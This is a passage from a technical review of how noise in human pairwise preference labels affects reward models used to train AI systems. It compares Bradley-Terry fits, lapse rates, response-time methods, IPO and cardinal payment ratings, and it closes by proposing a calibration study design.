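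$$0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09.$$

The theorem covers any win rate below 100%, but the example becomes unrealistic when the win rate is high. For agreeing responses to win 95% of the time and still have a lower average, the rare ones that lose would have to do so at odds of more than $10^{47}$ to 1.

This kind of average depends on the near-unanimous pairs, whose gaps are the hardest to estimate. If 10% of labels were random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the absurd responses would win 5.9% of the time instead of 1%. A plain Bradley-Terry model fitted to the comparisons with corrections would then put agreeing responses ahead by 0.05 on average.

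The average score also predicts the effect of training only when optimization is weak. With a penalty weight $\tau$ of 1 and the original scores, an AI that agreed half the time before training would agree 57% of the time afterward, because it would stop giving the absurd responses. Agreement would fall only if $\tau$ were above about 10, and then very slightly.

Average log odds can also be misleading when no set of scores fits the data. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing and two correcting responses in which the average log odds favor agreement by 0.32, but the fitted scores put agreement behind by 0.07. The advantage comes entirely from one pair with 98% agreement. They also prove a bound above which an advantage in average log odds rules out such a reversal. The bound is 0.22 if all the observed and fitted shares between agreeing and correcting responses lie between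 10% and 90% and the fit misses by 2 percentage points on average. It rises to 2.0 if the shares range from 1% to 99%.

### Noise of the assumed form

Errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly do much less harm, however common they are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested this by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true values. They used the scores to label 300,000 pairs of AI responses, then trained much smaller reward models on the labels. In one version, the response with the higher score always won. In the other, they drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model with a precision of 1, which reversed 33.6% of the labels.

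They then used each small model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and recorded the best true score it achieved. This score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, both with and without noise. The curve explained 99% of the variation without noise and 95% with it for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), and 99% and 96% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

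The growth is slow in both cases, since $\sqrt{\ln M}$ increases by only 40% when $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000. The researchers suggest that noisy labels require more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear. In their theory, noise lowers the guaranteed gain from $M$ comparisons but doesn't change the upper limit.

The matching curves show that true reward keeps growing in the same way with more data, but they don't show that noise is harmless. The experiment also favored the fit, because the noise had exactly the assumed form and precision, and no labels came from humans. A third of the labels can be wrong without distorting the fit if errors become rarer as the gap in value grows, in the way the model assumes. In Xing's example, the reversal would remain even with unlimited data.

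### When the order survives

If each response has one value and everyone chooses with the same precision, the better of two responses has the higher win rate against every other response. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks the responses correctly whatever the true link function is, provided people compare all pairs equally often. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that standard reward learning amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they would beat the others.

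When comparisons involve value gaps of different sizes, the wrong link function alone can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose the noise in each comparison is normal with a standard deviation of 1. People compare response A directly with D, which is 3 points worse, and prefer A 99.87% of the time. They compare B with D only through two intermediate responses, in three steps of 1.1 points each, and prefer the better response 86% of the time at each step. B is truly 3.3 points above D, so it is better than A, but a logistic fit puts A 6.6 above D and B only 5.6. The logistic model still matches every preference rate exactly, because the comparisons form no cycle.

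Aouad and colleagues prove that when people disagree, the majority on each pair still favors the response with the higher average value if individual values are spread symmetrically around that average. In their example, the minority with a strong objection breaks this symmetry.

Simulations suggest that a wrong noise distribution often does limited damage. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) compares the Bradley-Terry fit with a method that doesn't assume a particular shape for the noise. When the noise wasn't logistic, the Bradley-Terry fit was more biased overall, but its estimates of how measured features affect the outcome remained unbiased. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) infers probability distributions from comparisons, assuming the Bradley-Terry model at a fixed noise level. In tests on three simple distributions,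 the results changed fairly little when the true noise had a different shape or level. Neither set of simulations made some pairs harder to compare than others.

How much a wrong gap matters also depends on how developers use the scores. If they generate many responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, only the order counts, as Shapira and colleagues show, so taking the logarithm of every value doesn't change which response they keep. Training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps, but developers can correct for a uniform scaling error. If every score is twice as large as it should be, doubling the weight of the penalty produces exactly the same AI as the correct scores would have.

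## Noise models and questions that fit people better

Changing the penalty weight helps only when every score is off by the same factor. Correcting other errors requires a better model of the labels or more information than a choice between two responses provides.

### Lapses and uneven precision

The smallest change is to add a lapse rate to the training loss, as Christiano and colleagues did with an assumed 10%. This limits how far a single label can move the scores. If the model scores one response 10 points higher and a labeler picks the other, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is nearly 1 under the plain loss, but less than 0.001 with a 10% lapse rate. At a gap of 2, the lapse rate only reduces it from 0.88 to 0.60, so labels on close pairs keep most of their influence.

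Developers can't use a lapse rate from another setting, because it varies between tasks. In the experiments described earlier, it was around 0.6% for line lengths and 10% for Danish choices between gambles. Developers could measure their own by including pairs that nobody paying attention could get wrong. But a lapse rate only accounts for random answers, so it doesn't help if most labelers miss the same wrong dose.

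Labelers also differ in precision, by a factor of six in the experiment with tilted bars. Giving labeler $a$ a precision $\beta_a$ changes the model to

$$P_a(i \text{ over } j) = \sigma\big(\beta_a(r_i - r_j)\big).$$

Suppose two labelers with the same values judge two pairs, and the value gap in the second pair is three times that in the first. One labeler is right 90% of the time on the first pair and 99.9% on the second, while the other is right 70% and 93% of the time. Pooling their labels gives 80% and 96%, so a plain Bradley-Terry fit estimates that the second gap is only 2.3 times as large as the first. Fitting a separate precision for each labeler recovers the true factor of three.

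This works because both people judged the same pairs, so we can compare how noisy they are, though one person's precision still has to serve as the unit. But someone who prefers shorter answers than everyone else does will also look noisy, and the model will give their labels less influence.

A separate precision for each prompt is harder to estimate, because labels alone can't distinguish precision from the value gap. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as response times, ratings or known gaps.

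### When some options resemble each other

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, changed the logit to account for similar options. They were interested in robots that infer what people want from the paths they take. If a route to the left of an obstacle and a route to the right are equally good, a logit predicts that half of people go left. Adding two more routes on the right, almost identical to the first, lowers the prediction to a quarter. The LESS model avoids this by dividing each option's weight by how crowded its surroundings are:

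$$P(i) \propto \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_k s(i,k)},$$

where $s(i,k)$ is the similarity between options $i$ and $k$, and the sum includes the option itself.

In an online test, 47.5% of people went left when there was one good route on each side. In another group, which had one good route on the left and three on the right, 41% went left. For this second group, the logit predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. Bobu and colleagues report that the 41% differed significantly from the logit's prediction but not from LESS's. The evidence against the logit is weaker than this suggests, because their test treated the first group's 47.5% as exact, though it came from only about 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value against the logit to roughly 0.08.

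LESS reduces to the ordinary logit when only two responses are compared. Each response's total similarity is its similarity to itself plus its similarity to the other, so the two totals are equal and cancel. The later models that divide the value gap by a distance do apply to pairs, but He and Natenzon's proof implies that developers would have to measure the distances separately. Shubatt and Yang could calculate their distances from fees and payment dates, but an AI response doesn't come with a list of attributes and their values.

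### Predicting a distribution of scores

Another approach replaces each response's single score with a probability distribution over ratings. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$ is the chance that a rating drawn for $i$ is higher than one drawn for $j$:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_s p_i(s)\sum_{t<s} p_j(t).$$

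The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which the ratings are continuous and follow Gumbel distributions of the same shape. The general version allows some responses to be noisier than others. It can also represent disagreement, for example by giving a controversial joke a high probability of both a 2 and a 9.

This still doesn't show the size of a gap. The formula uses only the order of the ratings, so replacing the numbers 1 to 10 with their squares changes the gaps but none of the predicted choices. To anchor the scale, the paper adds labels of good, normal or bad. These show roughly where a response falls on the scale, but not whether the step from bad to normal is worth as much as the step from normal to good.

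The formula also handles ties badly, because it counts equal ratings as a win for neither side. If the predicted ratings for two responses are each spread evenly over ten levels, the formula gives each response a 45% chance of winning. If the model puts all its probability on a rating of 7 for both, the formula gives each a zero chance.

With 32 billion parameters, the model averaged 68.5 on three benchmarks, compared with 64.3 for a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion. The two started from different language models, so the difference may not come from the noise model. On the benchmark of human preferences, the Bradley-Terry model scored higher, 68.3 to 63.9. The benchmarks measure only which response gets the higher score, not whether the gaps between scores are the right size.

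### Limiting the influence of near-unanimous pairs

Gaps are hardest to estimate when nearly everyone agrees. IPO (identity preference optimization), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits how much such pairs can affect training. Like direct preference optimization (DPO), it needs no separate reward model. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the log odds that the AI gives the preferred response instead of the other one. DPO's loss, $-\ln\sigma(\tau h)$, keeps falling as $h$ grows. IPO instead uses

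$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

which is lowest at a fixed target. Here $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty for changing the AI.

If a share $p$ of labels favors one response in a pair, IPO's average loss on that pair is lowest when $\tau h = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Here $\tau h$ acts as the reward gap, which therefore can't exceed one half. Raising agreement from 98% to 99% adds 0.01 to the gap, the same as an increase from 50% to 51%. In the Bradley-Terry model, these changes add about 0.7 and 0.04, respectively.

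This makes training more stable, but a straight line is not a realistic link function. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, adding the gaps would imply that A beats C 130% of the time. IPO is better understood as a way to make the AI's responses win more often than as a way to infer how much better they are. It can't distinguish a fixed typo from a corrected drug dose if both win equally often. It doesn't prevent the reversal in Xing's example either. If people compare all three pairs equally often, IPO also ranks responses by their total share of wins, so B still ranks above the better response A.

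### Response times as a second signal

In the drift-diffusion model, people choose faster when the value gap is larger, and they continue to get faster after their choices have become almost unanimous. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use this to estimate the gap. They count a choice of the first option as 1 and a choice of the second as −1. If the drift rate $\mu$ is the value gap and $B$ is the person's threshold, then

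$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean decision time}} = \frac{\mu}{B}.$$

With a threshold of 1, people agree 99.8% of the time at a gap of 3 and 99.97% at a gap of 4. Distinguishing the two gaps using only choices would take thousands of labels. The mean decision times, 0.33 and 0.25 seconds, are much easier to tell apart.

The threshold $B$ distorts the two kinds of estimate in opposite directions. Choices alone give log odds of $2\mu B$ and the ratio gives $\mu/B$, so a cautious person seems to have strong preferences by the first estimate and weak ones by the second. Multiplying the two gives $2\mu^2$, which doesn't depend on the threshold. An estimator based on this product was less reliable than the simple ratio in tests by Li and colleagues, but each test involved a single person with a constant threshold.

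For these tests, they fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three earlier experiments, then simulated new choices and response times from the fitted models. Using response times reduced mistakes in identifying the person's favorite option in all three data sets. But the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the tests don't show how well the method works when people depart from it.

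Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to neural networks and to data that the developers didn't choose question by question. They designed their loss so that small errors in estimating average response times barely affect the learned reward. They prove that as rewards get larger, the error in a reward learned from choices alone grows exponentially, while the error with their method grows much more slowly. For a single pair and a threshold of 1, their formulas imply that learning from choices alone requires 1.2 times as many labels as their method at 73% agreement, 1.8 times as many at 88%, and 34 times as many at 99.8%. They tested the method on real images but simulated the choices and response times.

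Response times can also help when labelers disagree. In Aouad and colleagues' example, the 30% who strongly oppose a response should answer faster than the 70% who slightly prefer it, which would reveal that their objection is stronger. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) weight each choice by how quickly the person made it. They prove that the weighted average recovers the population's average value gap, even if every labeler is anonymous and answers only once. In data from an experiment on delayed payments, their estimates matched those of a method that was given the threshold, while estimates from choices alone remained biased regardless of the amount of data.

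The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a hasty labeler would look like someone with strong preferences. Accidental clicks could do even more damage. With a threshold of 1, a choice made after half a second has a weight of 1, but one made after a tenth of a second has a weight of 9.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that adapt to a new person from a few examples in their input. It shows that choices alone aren't enough to do this correctly for everyone, and that adding response times solves this problem if people follow a drift-diffusion model with a known threshold.

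Response times have so far been disappointing on real labels for AI text. *ResponseRank* tested them on MultiPref, a data set of paired AI responses, with each pair judged by four of 227 people. The method sorts comparisons by a sign of strong preference, such as a fast response, and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the comparisons at the top. It sorted each person's response times separately because some people are faster than others. The paper also tested two other signs of strong preference: the annotators' stated strength of preference ("slight" or "clear") and the agreement among the four annotators.

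Response times did not help. The annotators had to rate and justify their choices, so their recorded times included much more than the decision. Time spent reading long responses could also hide the effect. On RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, stated strength improved accuracy over a Bradley-Terry model by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.41$), and agreement improved it by 3.0 points. However, agreement measures how often people choose a response, which is the same information that the Bradley-Terry model uses.

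### Asking how much better a response is

Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proposes settling tradeoffs between prompts by asking people how much each improvement matters. They asked labelers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar on any prompt, which isn't true of points on a five-point scale.

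If $w$ is the stated amount for preferring $y'$ to $y$, the reward model minimizes

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2.$$

This requires no link function because, with enough ratings, errors that average zero cancel out, whatever their distribution. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with complete and accurate ratings, training on the resulting reward always selects the best available AI model.

Five labelers rated more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic data set. They said this took 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better response. Nobody paid for a better response, and some ratings used a reference improvement worth 1 instead of money. One labeler gave a full answer about data structures a high rating of 6.34 over a response containing only the error message "#NAME?". A slightly more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" got 0.13.

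Whitfill and Slocum tested whether Bradley-Terry gaps already contained the information in the ratings by training one AI model on the ratings and another on the choices alone, using DPO. On new pairs, the model trained on ratings predicted the ratings with 56% lower mean squared error than the other model. The ratings therefore contain a learnable pattern that is largely absent from the gaps inferred from choices.

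But the comparison favors the model trained on ratings, because its training minimized this kind of error. Part of the difference could also come from scale. Suppose the Bradley-Terry gaps and the ratings both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. The average squared error is then 1.4, and multiplying every gap by 0.3 would reduce it by 35%, to 0.91, without adding any information.

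The Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic distribution for errors on a given pair. How the gaps vary from one pair to another depends on which responses the researchers chose to compare. Whitfill and Slocum also cite the ratings' non-logistic distribution as evidence against the model, but the model doesn't require the ratings to follow a logistic distribution.

In their strongest test with people, labelers chose between two AI models that differed on only three prompts. Training on ratings favored the model that the labeler preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the ratings were right in 92% of those and the choices in 33%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because either answer counted as right when the labeler was indifferent. This result suggests that people's ratings reflect how they trade off one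 prompt against another. In a simulation with error-free ratings, training on ratings also achieved a 50% higher average reward.

The results of full training on the human ratings were more modest:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
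| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on ratings made the AI give more weight to the pairs that labelers considered important and less to style, but both versions were close to chance overall. With a weaker penalty for changing the AI, the shares in the first row became 50% and 65%, and with a stronger one, both fell to 34%, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

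The usual objection to ratings is that they are noisy and that people use scales differently. On a small set of shared examples, Whitfill and Slocum's labelers agreed only about 67% of the time. To put everyone on the same scale, the researchers divided each labeler's ratings by their standard deviation. This works if all labelers see similar prompts, but it would wrongly shrink the large ratings of someone given mostly medical questions.

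Ratings may also understate large differences. In Khaw and colleagues' experiment, students bidding on gambles raised their bids less than in proportion to the prize. If stated payments grew with the 0.8 power of value, an improvement worth 100 times as much as another would get a rating only about 40 times as high. If errors also grow with the rating, the squared loss gives the noisiest answers the most influence. A 30% error adds 0.09 to the loss when the correct rating is 1, but 900 when it is 100.

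None of this makes ratings worse than choices. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that people's stated values for lotteries were less noisy than their choices. Noise in ratings is also less of a problem in principle, because it can average out. The size of a gap inferred from choices, by contrast, depends on the noise.

### A study that would measure the noise

None of these repairs can be properly tested without pairs of responses whose true difference in quality is known. One way to get them is to use questions with a measurable outcome. For example, a customer might ask which services to buy, and each AI response could recommend a package that saves a known amount of money. Annotators would then choose the response that saves more. A calibration study could vary the following:

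| What changes | Example | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap | Savings of \$10 and \$12, or \$10 and \$20 | How quickly errors fall as the gap grows |
| Overall value | Savings of \$10 and \$12, or \$100 and \$102 | Whether errors depend on the gap or the ratio |
| Difficulty | One fee differs, or several differ in opposite directions | Whether precision depends on the pair |
| Stakes | A bonus of 5 cents or \$5 for a correct answer | Whether people take more care when more depends on it |
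| Repetition | The same pair again a week later | Whether people make random errors or repeat the same mistake |

Every annotator should see all combinations of gap, overall value, difficulty and stakes, so that differences between people don't get mixed up with differences between conditions. The study should also include some pairs with an obvious answer, to measure lapses. Recording response times and asking for ratings on some trials would test those methods on the same pairs.

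The repetitions would separate noise from stable mistakes, as in Shubatt and Yang's experiment with phone plans. More labels from the same person average out noise, but they don't remove a mistake the person makes every time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has 75 repeated judgments, far too few to compare conditions. It also tests its reward model only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference, because people's milder preferences were less consistent. This restriction is reasonable for testing a reward model, but a calibration study needs the close pairs, where errors are common enough to measure.

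Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 75% takes about 1,250 independent labels in each of two conditions, or 2,500 in total. This is the standard calculation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250.$$

In a logit model, a rise from 70% to 75% at the same value gap means precision has risen by 30%. Near unanimity, the study would need more labels, about 2,300 per condition to distinguish 98% from 99%.

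A study can use the same 2,500 labels to test several factors at once, because every label counts toward the comparison for each factor. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes about four times as many labels. For example, if higher stakes raised accuracy by 5 points more on easy pairs than on hard ones, detecting this would take about 10,000 labels. Labels from the same person aren't fully independent, so if the effects vary between people, the study would need more annotators, not just more labels from each.

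Even a study of this size would measure noise only for the kind of question it used. People who compare savings accurately may be much less precise when they compare poems or medical advice, and poems may have no independent measure of quality.
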